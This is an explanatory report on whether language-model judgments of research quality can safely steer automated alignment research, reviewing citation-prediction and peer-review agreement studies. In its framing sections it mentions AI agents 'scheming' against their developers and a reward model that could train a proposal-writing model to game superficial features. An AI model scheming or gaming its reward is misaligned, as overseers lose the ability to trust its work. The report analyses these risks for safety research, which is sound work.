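# Can machine judgments of research quality safely steer automated alignment research?

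## What it means to steer research with a machine judge

Steering research with a machine judge means letting a language model's judgments of research ideas affect which ideas people or other AI systems pursue. Suppose AI systems have written a hundred proposals for alignment research, and a laboratory has enough computing power to pursue five. An experienced researcher could take a week or more to read all hundred carefully, and in that week the same systems could write several hundred more. A language model can score all hundred in minutes. Whether the laboratory should then run the five highest-scoring proposals depends on what the scores measure and on what happens when they are wrong.

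Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. It includes training methods that make a model less likely to deceive, tests that tempt a model to misbehave, and attempts to read a model's internal workings. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that the central difficulty is generalisation, because a model learns its values in training and then meets situations unlike any it was trained on. He says the field has no satisfactory theory of how models generalise and probably will not get one soon without help from more powerful AI.

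### The plan to automate alignment research

That is one reason to want AI systems to do much of the work themselves, and speed is another. In *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic notes that frontier models already help develop their successors, and asks whether they can give alignment researchers the same help. If they cannot, AI will speed up the development of new models but not the work of the people who check them.

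In July 2023 OpenAI announced a project called superalignment. Jan Leike, who then co-led it, explained in an interview, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), how AI would take over the team's work. He pictured it taking over one type of task at a time across the whole team, rather than replacing employees one by one, until it did 99 or 99.9% of the tasks. Research output might then grow a hundredfold or a thousandfold, provided people could keep up with the tasks that remained. Someone who used to spend 1% of their time on a task can do at most a hundred times as much of it. Deciding which research is worth doing is a likely candidate for that last 1%, which is why a machine judge looks so attractive.

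Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, doubt the plan, but their paper *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the fullest recent sketch of it. They model AI development as a sequence of agents. Agent N, working with human researchers, does the alignment research for Agent N+1 and helps to produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate, based on all the evidence, of how likely Agent N+1 is to be safe. Their narrower version is the probability that Agent N+1 is not "scheming", meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. If the estimate is good enough, the developers deploy Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2. The chain needs a trustworthy Agent 0 and steps small enough that each agent can do the research its successor requires.

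At an early stage, people set the research directions and assemble the safety assessment, while the agents run experiments, tune training methods against metrics that people have chosen, build test environments and monitor other models. Later, the agents propose directions, and even new metrics and research paradigms. They also increasingly assemble the safety case (the argument and evidence for deployment) for their own successors. People then evaluate finished work and allocate resources, like the laboratory with a hundred proposals and compute for five. Bowkis and colleagues compare this role to that of a funding body.

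### What laboratories delegate now

In September 2026 OpenAI said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its research organisation used 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour by mid-August. The company also found that the agents' output had grown since January in every phase of research, from deciding what to work on to communicating results, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. People "judge which ideas and results to pursue", and they intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. OpenAI wants an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

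Anthropic draws the line in nearly the same place. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged as of May 2026, and that Claude can match or outperform skilled people at executing a well-specified experiment. Large gaps remain in choosing goals. Anthropic counts "research taste" as a human advantage for now, meaning a sense of what is worth working on, which findings are reliable and when to give up on an approach. Its system card for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, places the model well below Anthropic's own researchers and engineers in AI research and development. At Google DeepMind, Shah and Farquhar's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* describes automated audits, as well as agents that show safety researchers how a technique has changed a model's behaviour, both of which are tools for people who have already decided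 what to study.

Part of Anthropic's evidence is itself a machine judgment of research decisions. The company collected 129 moments from real research sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour, showed various Claude models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had suggested the better step. The best model of November 2025 won 51% of these comparisons, and the best of April 2026 won 64%. The trend is informative, but the win rates themselves are hard to interpret because Anthropic, as it acknowledges, deliberately picked moments when the human choice had room for improvement. The judge also had hindsight, which isn't available to anyone choosing among proposals that haven't been carried out.

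Agents already choose their own approach to problems that people have picked. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner gave Claude-based agents ten known failures to reduce, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Each agent read the literature, ranked a few candidate methods, wrote up its favourite and trained a small model with it. Agents that started from experienced safety researchers' ideas did no better than agents that picked their own. But each trial needed only about half an hour on one processor, and benchmarks scored the result, so a poor choice wasted little time. The agents tried 1,601 methods in all, and a poor choice would matter more to a laboratory that could run only five trials.

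### Adviser, filter and training signal

How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on how the laboratory uses it. When the judge is an adviser, it scores or comments on each proposal, but a researcher reads the proposals and makes the decision. A wrong score wastes some of the researcher's time or changes a close decision, but the researcher can still choose the misjudged proposal. This protection depends on the researcher thinking independently. In a fact-checking study described by Shah and Farquhar, AI-generated evidence helped human raters a great deal, but adding the AI's reasoning and confidence could lead them to trust it too much and make them less accurate overall. A researcher with a hundred proposals and one afternoon to review them will also probably read only the ten with the highest scores, so an adviser can become a filter without anyone intending it.

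A filter determines which proposals the human sees. The researcher may notice a bad proposal that it lets through, but nobody finds out about a good one that it rejects, so the filter will look more accurate than it is. Chen and colleagues tried a small version of this in two extra runs, on sycophancy and on power seeking, where the agents could pursue a method only if a language model rated it novel enough. The winning methods were rated more novel than the human researchers' ideas and did at least as well on the benchmarks the agents were optimising. In a separate open-ended audit, the novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. The researchers could see this mixed result only because they had runs without the filter for comparison.

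In the third position, the judge serves as a reward model, and its scores are used to train the model that writes the proposals. Developers already do something like this for behaviour. Pachocki describes reinforcement learning in which a grader, usually an AI, checks a model's actions against a written specification and the model is rewarded accordingly. He calls the approach effective in the average case but potentially brittle. Suppose a laboratory did the same for research proposals, and its judge overrated confident claims and long lists of related work. An adviser or filter with this bias would misrank some of the hundred proposals, but a reward model would train the writing model to produce these features, and the next hundred proposals would all have them. Reading all of the new proposals would not help much, because the better ones may not be among them.

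### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some research tasks hardly need a judge. Bowkis and colleagues, following Leike, place tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has clear criteria for success, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree, as they do about what a paper's results imply. Fuzziness alone need not be a problem. The rule for deciding whether a photograph contains a bus is hard to write down, yet anybody can check the answer. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgment on them is systematically flawed. Bowkis and colleagues call such tasks hard to supervise and count steering a body of research among them.

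The distinction applies within alignment research. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) separates designing and running experiments from deciding what to measure. He expects AI systems to do a lot of the first before long. The two are tightly intertwined in current practice, but he thinks the second will be harder to automate because there is no verifiable signal of progress. In a forum post, *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench*, frmsaul (2026) argues similarly that people can delegate tasks with an easily checked numerical result, even to AI systems they do not trust, but that somebody still has to decide which numbers are worth raising.

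Alignment proposals are also harder to test. A chemist can usually find out whether a proposal was good by running the reaction, but an alignment researcher cannot put a powerful and possibly misaligned system in a position to do serious harm and wait to see what it does. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that this lack of safe feedback from outcomes may be part of what makes a task fuzzy.

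### How to score a judge

Nobody can look up the true value of a proposal, so studies compare machine judges' assessments with a proxy, a measurable stand-in for research quality. Common proxies are the citations a paper later collects, the scores reviewers gave it, and experts' ratings of its novelty. Studies usually measure agreement with the proxy by pairwise accuracy or rank correlation. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the item that the proxy ranks higher, so guessing yields 50%. Spearman's rank correlation compares two complete rankings. It is 1 if they are identical, -1 if one is the exact reverse of the other, and 0 on average if they are unrelated. For n items without ties, it equals 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the difference between an item's positions in the two rankings.

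For example, a panel of experts might rank five papers from A (best) to E (worst), and two machine judges might rank the same papers.

| | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | A | B | C | D | E |
| Judge P | B | C | A | D | E |
| Judge Q | A | B | D | E | C |

Five papers make ten pairs. Judge P gets two of them wrong by ranking both B and C above A, and Judge Q gets two wrong by ranking D and E above C. Both therefore have a pairwise accuracy of 80%. Each judge also puts one paper two places off and two papers one place off, so Σd² is 6 and the rank correlation is 1 − 36/120, or 0.7. But if a laboratory had the money to follow up only two papers, Q's ranking would lead it to choose A and B, as the panel would. P's ranking would lead it to choose B and C and miss the best of the five. Both measures average over the whole list, so they don't show how well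 a judge picks the top papers, which are the only ones that matter for this funding decision.

Whether 80% is a good score also depends on the human baseline, which is how well one qualified person's judgment predicts another's on the same items. A judge at 80% predicts the panel better than a second expert who agrees with it on 60% of pairs, but worse than one who agrees on 90%. A high baseline shows that experts agree, but they can still be wrong. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and a machine judge trained on their opinions would have predicted those opinions very well. For alignment, the most relevant items are alignment research proposals, which the TASTE benchmark uses.

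### What "safely" would require

A judge is useful if it chooses better than whatever the laboratory would otherwise rely on, which might be a committee, a senior researcher's hunch or a lottery, even if most of its choices are wrong. If ten of the hundred proposals are worth running, five drawn at random will include half a good one on average. A judge whose top five include two good ones does four times as well, despite being wrong about the other three. The same judge could still be a bad replacement for a researcher who would have found four.

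The judge's errors also have to be discovered. When the judge acts as a filter, this means trying some of the proposals it rejected, for instance by giving one of the five places to a proposal drawn at random from the other ninety-five. This takes a lot of resources, and it works best when the research is crisp enough for the result to show whether the choice was good. Bowkis and colleagues argue that errors on fuzzy tasks are likely to go undetected.

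The remaining requirement is that the judge must not keep discarding the same important directions. Average accuracy barely reflects this. Suppose the four best proposals of the hundred all belong to one unfashionable line of work, and a judge ranks those four last but otherwise orders the hundred perfectly. It gets 384 of the 4,950 pairs wrong, for a pairwise accuracy of 92%, yet its top five include none of the best four. Human funders have blind spots too, but there are many funders, and a proposal that one turns down can go to another. If every laboratory used the same model as its judge, a rejected proposal would get the same judgment everywhere.

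Agents that choose their own projects already tend to choose similar ones. *Dear autonomous researcher* (Fantl, 2026) reports that a short set of instructions can stop research agents from duplicating one another's projects. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 98% of the methods that agents proposed for reducing sycophancy used the same basic technique, which was already prominent in the literature. The agents' scores still kept rising, and the range of ideas they explored did not correlate with how well they did. So exploring similar ideas may do little harm where a good benchmark exists. Without one, a laboratory could not see from a falling score that the neglected directions mattered.

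## Predicting which papers will be cited

Citations are the easiest proxy for research quality to collect, because the counts are public, millions of papers have them, and nobody has to pay experts to read the papers. But the judge in a citation study reads finished papers rather than proposals, and a citation shows only that another author mentioned the paper.

### A judge trained on citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained a family of models called Scientific Judge to read the titles and abstracts of two papers and predict which has more citations. They define a paper's potential impact as its expected citations added up over all future years:

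I(p) = lim (N→∞) Σ E[cₜ(p)], summed over t = 1, …, N

Here cₜ(p) is the number of new citations that paper p receives in year t. A judge's ability is its accuracy at predicting which of two papers, matched by field and date, has the higher I. Researchers can't observe the limit, so in practice they use as the label whichever paper had more citations when they checked.

The training data came from 2.1 million papers on the preprint server arXiv. Tong and colleagues paired papers from the same subfield and roughly the same date, so that the model couldn't answer correctly just by choosing the older paper or the one from the busier field. They kept a pair only if the citation gap was at least 8 and at least 30% of the more-cited paper's count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. For each pair, the model wrote out its reasoning and an answer eight times. Each response received a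 reward of 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong, and training made the above-average responses more likely. Because the reward depended only on the answer, the model could use any cue that predicted citations.

On 1,000 new pairs, the best trained judge, built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, scored 82.7%, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model, scored 81.6% without this training, a difference of eleven pairs that could easily be chance. The trained judge led in physics and mathematics, but in computer science, where most alignment research would fall, it scored 83.5%, behind GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87.5% and two other models without this training.

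These percentages count a pair as correct only if the judge chose the right paper in both orders. Tong and colleagues used this rule because language models often favour whichever item they see first. Random guessing therefore scores about 25%, not 50%, and a model that always names the first paper scores 0, which probably explains why the smallest untrained model scored only 5.3%. If a judge is right in both orders on a share c of the pairs, and changes its answer with the order on a share f, its ordinary pairwise accuracy is c + f/2. For the best judge, this must lie between 82.7% and about 91%, so the scoring rule makes it look slightly worse than it would in most other studies.

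The choice of test pairs makes citation prediction look more accurate. The main test used only pairs in which one paper had at least 32 more citations than the other and at least twice as many. This rule excludes, for example, a pair with 60 and 40 citations.

Tong and colleagues also checked whether the judge had only learned shortcuts. It scored 83.1% on 904 pairs of papers from 2025, all published after the training papers. They then built 541 pairs in which both papers were linked to the same computer science professor and came from the same quarter and subfield, and 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training improved the two Qwen3 judges by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points on these two sets, compared with 13.0 and 19.2 points on the main test. So author, institution and topic cannot explain the whole gain, although they may explain some of it.

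The judge did less well far from its training data. On 160 pairs of biology preprints, it picked the more-cited paper 70.6% of the time, even though that paper had at least four times as many citations. On pairs of submissions to ICLR, a machine learning conference, it picked the paper with the higher review score 88.5% of the time, but the two papers in each pair came from opposite ends of the ratings, typically about six points apart on a ten-point scale.

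Other work supports the finding that training helps. Zhao, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *From Words to Worth*, had already trained a model to predict impact from titles and abstracts alone. *SciImpact* (2026) covers 215,928 pairs in 19 fields, with labels that include awards, patents and media attention as well as citations. The performance of untrained models varied widely between fields and measures, and trained models with 4 billion parameters beat much larger untrained ones. In *LLM4Impact* (2026), which samples two million papers from 2005 to 2020, untrained language models were the worst predictors. GPT-5.4 Thinking's strong results suggest that the best general models are closing this gap, at least on pairs with large differences.

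### Why models failed on TastyBench

*TastyBench*, an early research update on a forum, reports nearly the opposite result. It tested whether models could predict citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gains citations, estimated by fitting a straight line to the cumulative count. The researchers started with 200 papers on reinforcement learning and language models from January to March 2024, all with at least 20 citations, and kept the 38 that offered algorithmic improvements for mathematics, coding and reasoning. A language model reduced each paper to its core idea, a judge compared the ideas in pairs, and the researchers ranked them from the results using Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 were about equally bad at predicting velocity, whichever of three prompts they received.

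The two studies gave their judges very different pairs of papers. Scientific Judge compared papers whose citation counts differed by at least a factor of two. TastyBench ranked all 38 papers against one another, including papers with almost the same citation velocity, after removing every paper that had attracted little attention.

The same judge can look almost useless or quite good at predicting which of two papers will be cited more, depending on which pairs the researchers choose. Suppose, in a simple model, that the logarithms of citation counts follow a bell curve and a judge's scores have a correlation of r = 0.5 with them. If two papers' log citation counts are d standard deviations apart, the judge orders the papers correctly with probability Φ(rd/√(2(1 − r²))), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This probability is 54% when the papers are a quarter of a standard deviation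 apart, 66% when they are one apart and 79% when they are two apart.

Preselection similarly lowers correlations. If dropping the little-cited papers halves the spread of the logarithms, a judge's correlation falls from 0.5 to about 0.28. With 38 papers, an unrelated ranking will produce a correlation beyond ±0.32 about one time in twenty. TastyBench could therefore easily have missed a judge that was moderately good across the whole literature.

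Large citation gaps and preselection can thus explain much of the disagreement. A breakdown of results by gap size would settle this, but neither study reports one. Having a narrow topic seems to matter less, since Scientific Judge's training still helped on closely matched topics when the citation gap stayed large. The amount of text may also matter. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on TastyBench rose to 0.525 with the full introductions and methods sections, but those sections often discuss the paper's results, which a proposal could not contain. Summaries of 300 to 400 words did not help much.

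A laboratory choosing among a hundred competent proposals for alignment research would face a task closer to TastyBench's than to Scientific Judge's. The proposals would probably all be on related topics, and simple checks would already have removed the hopeless ones. Scientific Judge's 82.7% is therefore weak evidence of how well a model would make that choice. TastyBench is also weak evidence, because it is small and has no human baseline. TastyBench concludes only that the models lack superhuman research taste, and does not claim that they are worse than people.

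### Papers that reviewers rejected

If a machine judge could find good papers that human reviewers had turned down, that would be a strong argument for using one. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, tested this with 2,365 papers that machine learning conferences had rejected and that later appeared elsewhere. They first trained a model with 7 billion parameters to imitate human reviews and ratings. They then trained it further on 5,567 accepted papers, with a reward that depended on citations:

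R = 10 − 1.8 |r − min(10, c/5)|, plus 4 if c > 150 and r ≥ 7

r is the model's rating of the paper and c is the paper's citation count. The target rating rises with citations to a maximum of 10 at 50 citations, and the model gets a bonus for rating a very highly cited paper 7 or above.

The ratings had a rank correlation of 0.612 with later citations across all 2,365 rejected papers. The paper gives more prominence to a correlation of 0.776, but that covers only the 1,000 papers that went on to collect the most citations. An editor could not have known which papers these would be when they were submitted, so 0.612 is the relevant figure. It is hard to reconcile, however, with the 0.79 reported for a random fifth of the same papers. A random sample of 473 papers should give about the same correlation as the full set, and chance cannot plausibly explain so large a difference.

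The comparison with human reviewers has a bigger problem, which is that its results seem inconsistent. Rasool and colleagues report a correlation of 0.492 between reviewers' ratings and citations across the 1,000 papers. But when they sort the papers by citations into ten groups of 100, the average rating is 5.32 in the most cited group, which averaged 214 citations, and 5.06 in the least cited, which averaged 6.1. The eight groups in between show no clear trend.

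The average human ratings differ far too little between groups for a correlation of 0.492. Only 1.4% of the 211 most-cited papers had an average human rating of 7 or more, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.8 points if the ratings roughly follow a bell curve. With that spread, the group averages imply a correlation of about 0.06. Even if reviewers had ordered the papers perfectly within every group, the correlation would stay below 0.2, so either the averages or the 0.492 must be wrong. If the averages are right, reviewers did worse than reported and the model's lead is larger, but the paper doesn't provide a usable human baseline. The model's averages do fall fairly steadily, from 6.48 to 5.37, so it seems to have picked up a real signal.

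This signal was much less useful for picking a few papers than the correlations suggest. Rasool and colleagues took another 91 rejected papers, 20 of which had at least 29 citations, and used each method to flag nine. ReviewGuard found three of the 20 and the human ratings found one, while a random draw of nine would include two on average. When the researchers defined success by comparing papers within the same field and year, ReviewGuard found two, no better than chance. The sample is tiny, but it tests the decision a filter has to make.

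### Leakage and forecasts beyond the training period

All of these scores could be too high because of leakage, which happens when a model's training data contain information about the outcome it is supposed to predict. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) explains that text can reveal the outcome if it was written after the date from which the model is supposed to be forecasting but before its training data end. For a paper from January 2024, such text might include surveys that discuss it, software that implements it and hundreds of later papers that build on it. Even if the model doesn't remember the citation count, it can guess that the paper is highly cited because the title is familiar.

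*LLM-Metrics* (Shen, Zhao and Zhu, 2026) tested how well familiarity alone predicts a paper's citations. It gave 17 models multiple-choice questions about the titles, authors, methods and venues of 549 computer science papers. The models' recall of a paper had a rank correlation of 0.15 with its citations. This corresponds to roughly 55% accuracy at picking the more cited paper from a random pair, so familiarity of this kind is too weak a predictor to explain Scientific Judge's results. But the largest model tested had only 72 billion parameters, and frontier models may remember more.

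Simple precautions don't reliably remove leakage. In *TEMPO* (2026), models forecasting stocks were told to ignore anything they had learned after a certain date, but they still cited later closing prices. Another precaution is to check that accuracy holds up on the newest test items. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), a study of clinical trials, this check seemed to rule out memorisation, but every trial in the test had reached its primary completion before Claude's training data ended. LLM4Impact treats the poor scores of untrained models as proof that they cannot recall citation counts. The scores are evidence against exact recall, but a model that vaguely remembered the famous papers could still score badly on a sample of mostly obscure ones.

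Tong and colleagues ran a cleaner test on 194 pairs of papers from September to December 2025, after both Qwen3 models were released. The larger judge scored 81.4%, compared with 83.4% on pairs from January to July. This is the best evidence here that a machine judge can forecast citations rather than recall them. However, the researchers did not test GPT-5.4 Thinking or any other frontier model on the 2025 papers. The training labels also appear to use citation counts from about December 2025, so the judge had learned which subjects researchers were citing that year. A laboratory could legitimately keep its judge up to date in the same way, but the test doesn't show that the judge could predict a change in which subjects get cited.

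In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether frontier models could predict citations of later papers. They gave each model the titles, abstracts, authors and citation counts of language-processing papers from 2021 to 2024, but no internet access, and asked which of four papers from the same 2025 conference would have the most citations by November 2025. Most of the models were forecasting from January 2025, but GPT-5.2, whose training data run to the end of August 2025, could already have seen some of the papers. Letting models search the older papers with software tools improved their citation forecasts by about 10 percentage points on average over answering directly.

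In the same benchmark, models place papers in one of four tiers, from a lesser form of acceptance to a best-paper award. On 122 papers from 2025, the best model was right 33.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Some failures had little to do with judgment, since more than a quarter of the agent runs the researchers examined ran out of steps before giving an answer. The comparison with older papers gave no consistent sign of leakage either. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy fell from 47.2% on papers from before the cutoff to 29.5% on later ones, as it would if the model had relied on memory, but GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 28.7%.

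In *Are Large Language Models able to Predict Highly Cited Papers?*, Ye, Hou and colleagues (2026) asked four models whether each of 78,193 statistics papers would become highly cited. The papers dated from 1991 to 2020, so the test was not a true forecast. DeepSeek V3, the model they eventually chose, labelled 77% of the papers in the top 5% for their year as highly cited, along with 16% of the rest. As a result, only about one in five of the papers it labelled highly cited was in the top 5%. Its overall accuracy was 83.5%, but a program that always answered no would have scored 95%.

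These papers were between five and thirty-four years old when the researchers collected the citation counts, and some are among the most famous in statistics. The researchers argue that a model could not use its memory of them because the prompt never gives the threshold for "highly cited", but a model that recognises a famous paper doesn't need the threshold. The prompt also includes the journal's name, and in the worked example for 2001 to 2005, the three highly cited papers come from leading journals while the others mostly come from less prominent ones. A model could learn from this to judge papers by their journals. The researchers later made predictions for 11,974 papers from 2021 to 2023 but never scored those predictions.

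| Test | Papers published | Citations counted | Could the model have seen signs of the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, main test | up to 2024 | about December 2025 | Yes, especially the newer models |
| Tong and colleagues, latest pairs | September to December 2025 | July 2026 | Not before the citation training |
| *TastyBench* | January to March 2024 | first 15 months | Probably |
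| Rasool and colleagues | 2018 to 2025 | December 2025 | Yes, for the older papers |
| Ye, Chen and colleagues | 2025 | November 2025 | No, except perhaps GPT-5.2 |
| Ye, Hou and colleagues | 1991 to 2020 | August 2025 | Yes |

Leakage would have raised the scores on TastyBench, where the models failed anyway, so it makes that result slightly more damaging for them.

### What citations reward and what they miss

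Even a perfect forecast of citations would only predict how much attention a paper gets. Popular topics attract more attention, and fairly crude methods can exploit this. In tests by Rasool and colleagues, a simple statistical model that used only the year, conference, topic, authors, title and abstract reached a correlation of 0.53 with citations. The models in the statistics study seemed to overrate whatever was current. DeepSeek V3 predicted success for 12.6% of the papers from 2001 to 2005 and for 27.8% of those from 2016 to 2020, although success meant being in the top 5%, so the true share was the same in both periods. Among the newest papers, the ones it rated likely to succeed clustered around causal inference, Bayesian methods and machine learning.

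Methods that many people can reuse also get more citations. In an example from Tong and colleagues, Scientific Judge compared a new algorithm for training language models with a technique for generating training data, published a week apart. It correctly predicted that the algorithm would be cited more, reasoning that optimisation methods last longer while data pipelines change frequently. That reasoning is sensible for predicting citations, but it doesn't test whether the algorithm works as described. Rasool and colleagues similarly observe that applied papers and benchmarks usually collect more citations than theoretical work of comparable quality. Scientific Judge also picked the paper with more online attention in 86.3% of pairs, although it was trained only on citations.

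Rigour is harder for these judges to assess. Scientific Judge reads only titles and abstracts. ReviewGuard also reads the beginning of the paper, but when the researchers removed everything except the title and abstract, its correlation on the 1,000 most-cited papers fell only from 0.776 to 0.741. Almost all the information it relies on is therefore in the authors' own description of their work. A flawed experiment with a confident abstract could score as well as a sound one, which is a particular risk when the judge serves as a reward model. Tong and colleagues have already used Scientific Judge this way to train a second model, Scientific Thinker, to propose ideas.

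Work that is slow to find an audience is also at a disadvantage. Ye, Hou and colleagues note that some groundbreaking papers reach their citation peak a decade or more after publication. Tong and colleagues' citation counts for 2025 papers cover about seven to nineteen months, and those in Proof of Time cover less than a year. Both tests count a paper that will matter in 2035 as a failure if few people cite it at first. Pairwise accuracy can add to this preference for safe choices, because it counts a missed breakthrough the same as any other wrong pair.

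### Citations and alignment research

None of these studies measures how well citations track the value of alignment research, and the link may well be looser than in the fields they cover. Some alignment research never enters the citation record in the usual way, since laboratories publish many of their results on their own websites and TastyBench itself appeared as a forum post. Citations also don't show why researchers use a method. If a training technique makes models both more obedient and more profitable, companies will adopt it and papers will cite it, whether or not it would work in a more capable system. A careful demonstration that a popular monitoring method fails might prevent a serious mistake but collect few citations, because it gives other researchers nothing to build on.

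Researchers could test the link directly by asking experienced alignment researchers to rate papers from several years ago without seeing the citation counts, then comparing the ratings with the counts. Until somebody does, a citation forecast is a reasonable way to guess which new papers researchers will soon be discussing, but a poor reason to reject a proposal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) avoided the problem by scoring models against researchers' preferences between alignment proposals.

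## Agreement with human peer reviewers

Peer reviewers read a whole paper and judge whether its claims hold up, which citation counts don't measure. Conferences such as ICLR publish their reviews, so researchers can compare a machine judge's scores with those of several experts on the same paper. But reviewers often disagree with one another, which limits how much any judge can agree with them.

### How far reviewers agree

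In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence had two committees separately review about a tenth of the submissions to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Their 2021 paper, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, reports that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, and that each rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) describe a larger repeat of the experiment from 2021 in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*. The committees disagreed on 23.0% of 882 papers, and would have disagreed on 35.1% if both had accepted papers at random at the same rate. About half of the accepted list would again have changed with a different committee. Agreement was no better on the papers chosen for a talk or a "spotlight". The two committees chose 29 and 25 of these, with three in common, and in 26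 of the 54 cases the other committee rejected the paper.

The average scores of the two 2021 committees had a correlation of 0.58. Suppose each average is the sum of a quality that both committees see and noise that they do not share. A judge that measured this quality perfectly would then have a correlation of √0.58, or about 0.76, with either committee. To do better, it would have to predict the quirks of that committee's reviewers.

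Accuracy on accept/reject decisions can mislead when most papers are rejected. The committees gave the same verdict on 77.0% of the papers, but a program that rejected everything would have matched a committee 77.3% of the time. On a sample with equal numbers of accepted and rejected papers, that program would match a committee only half the time, while one committee would match the other about 67% of the time. This is because one committee accepts 49% of the papers that the other accepted and rejects 85% of those that the other rejected.

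Individual reviewers agree much less than committees do. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) fits a statistical model to ICLR's first-round ratings and estimates that the correlation between two reviews of the same paper fell from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027. Until at least 2025, the typical gap between two ratings of one paper hardly changed, but the papers themselves became harder to tell apart.

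### Predicting acceptance

*ReviewerToo* (Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that predicts whether ICLR accepted a paper nearly as accurately as the average human reviewer. The system was tested on 1,963 submissions from 2025, using the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. The model played several reviewers with different priorities, such as a theorist who cares about formal arguments and an empiricist who cares about experiments. It then played the author replying to them, and finally an area chair, the senior researcher who recommends a decision. The full ensemble classified 81.8% of the papers correctly, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer. The best single reviewer persona reached 71.9%, and a majority vote of all the personas reached 75.1%.

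The human reviewers had an unfair advantage because their own ratings had helped to determine the decisions. People who had no part in the decisions would do worse, as the 67% for a second NeurIPS committee suggests. This doesn't show that the ensemble is better than a committee, because the ICLR sample was probably easier to judge. Sahu and colleagues included all 593 papers chosen for talks or spotlights, but only 300 of the 3,115 accepted as ordinary posters. More than half of the "rejected" papers had been withdrawn or turned away without a full review. The sample therefore had a smaller share of papers near the acceptance line, which are the hardest to judge, than the conference did.

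*How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez, August 2026) compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 by having each review 300 submissions to ICLR 2026. ICLR had accepted a third of these as talks and a third as posters, and rejected the rest. The researchers matched the three groups by topic, removed the decisions from the PDFs and turned off web search.

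All three models rated the accepted papers higher than the rejected ones. For GPT-5.4 and Claude, the median rating was 6 for accepted papers and 4 for rejected ones, the same as for the human reviewers. Gemini's medians were 8 and 6, and it gave 16 of the 100 rejected papers an 8 ("accept, good paper"). A laboratory that funded every proposal rated 6 or above would therefore fund far more with Gemini as its judge than with Claude, even if both models ranked the proposals identically.

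None of the models rated the talks significantly higher than the posters, although the human reviewers did. This counts against using a model to pick the best five proposals out of a hundred, but the comparison favored the human reviewers. Their ratings had helped to decide which papers became talks, and were averages over several reviewers, whereas each model gave one rating on a six-level scale. The NeurIPS committees hardly agreed on the top papers either. The study of talks and posters reports only medians and significance tests, so it doesn't show how often a model would pick the accepted paper from a pair.

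The written reviews also differed in emphasis. The models' reviews more often criticized a paper for comparing its method with too few existing ones, while the human reviewers more often raised computing costs.

### Score compression

Some machine judges barely distinguish between papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (*Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, 2026) had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, write complete reviews of 540 papers from ICLR 2025. Almost all of its ratings were between 6 and 7 on a ten-point scale, whatever human reviewers thought of the paper. This score compression benefited the weakest papers most. Human reviewers who seemed to have used a language model to write their reviews were also lenient towards weak papers, but only by about half a point. Their ratings still rose with quality.

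GPT-4o was lenient in some roles but stricter than ICLR as an area chair. When Sharma and colleagues gave it the human reviews of 230 papers and asked it to make the decisions, it accepted 19.1% of the papers, while ICLR had accepted 46.5%.

A judge that adds two points to every score still ranks proposals correctly, and a laboratory can raise its threshold by two points to compensate. Compressed scores are harder to correct. If a judge gives 80 of 100 proposals a 7 and none a higher score, the laboratory would have to pick its five at random from those 80. Asking for finer scores or pairwise comparisons may help, but only if the judge can tell the proposals apart.

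Newer models differ widely in how highly they rate papers. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (Leysen, Daniëls and colleagues, 2026) ran six AI reviewers on 150 submissions to ICLR 2027 in October and November 2026. Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 3.95 out of 10, Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 4.29, and Gemini 4 Argon averaged 6.60. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Jev, a model that outputs probabilities rather than text, averaged between 7.7 and 8.5. These three rated at least 96% of the papers a weak accept or better, although ICLR had accepted 27.4% of submissions the year before.

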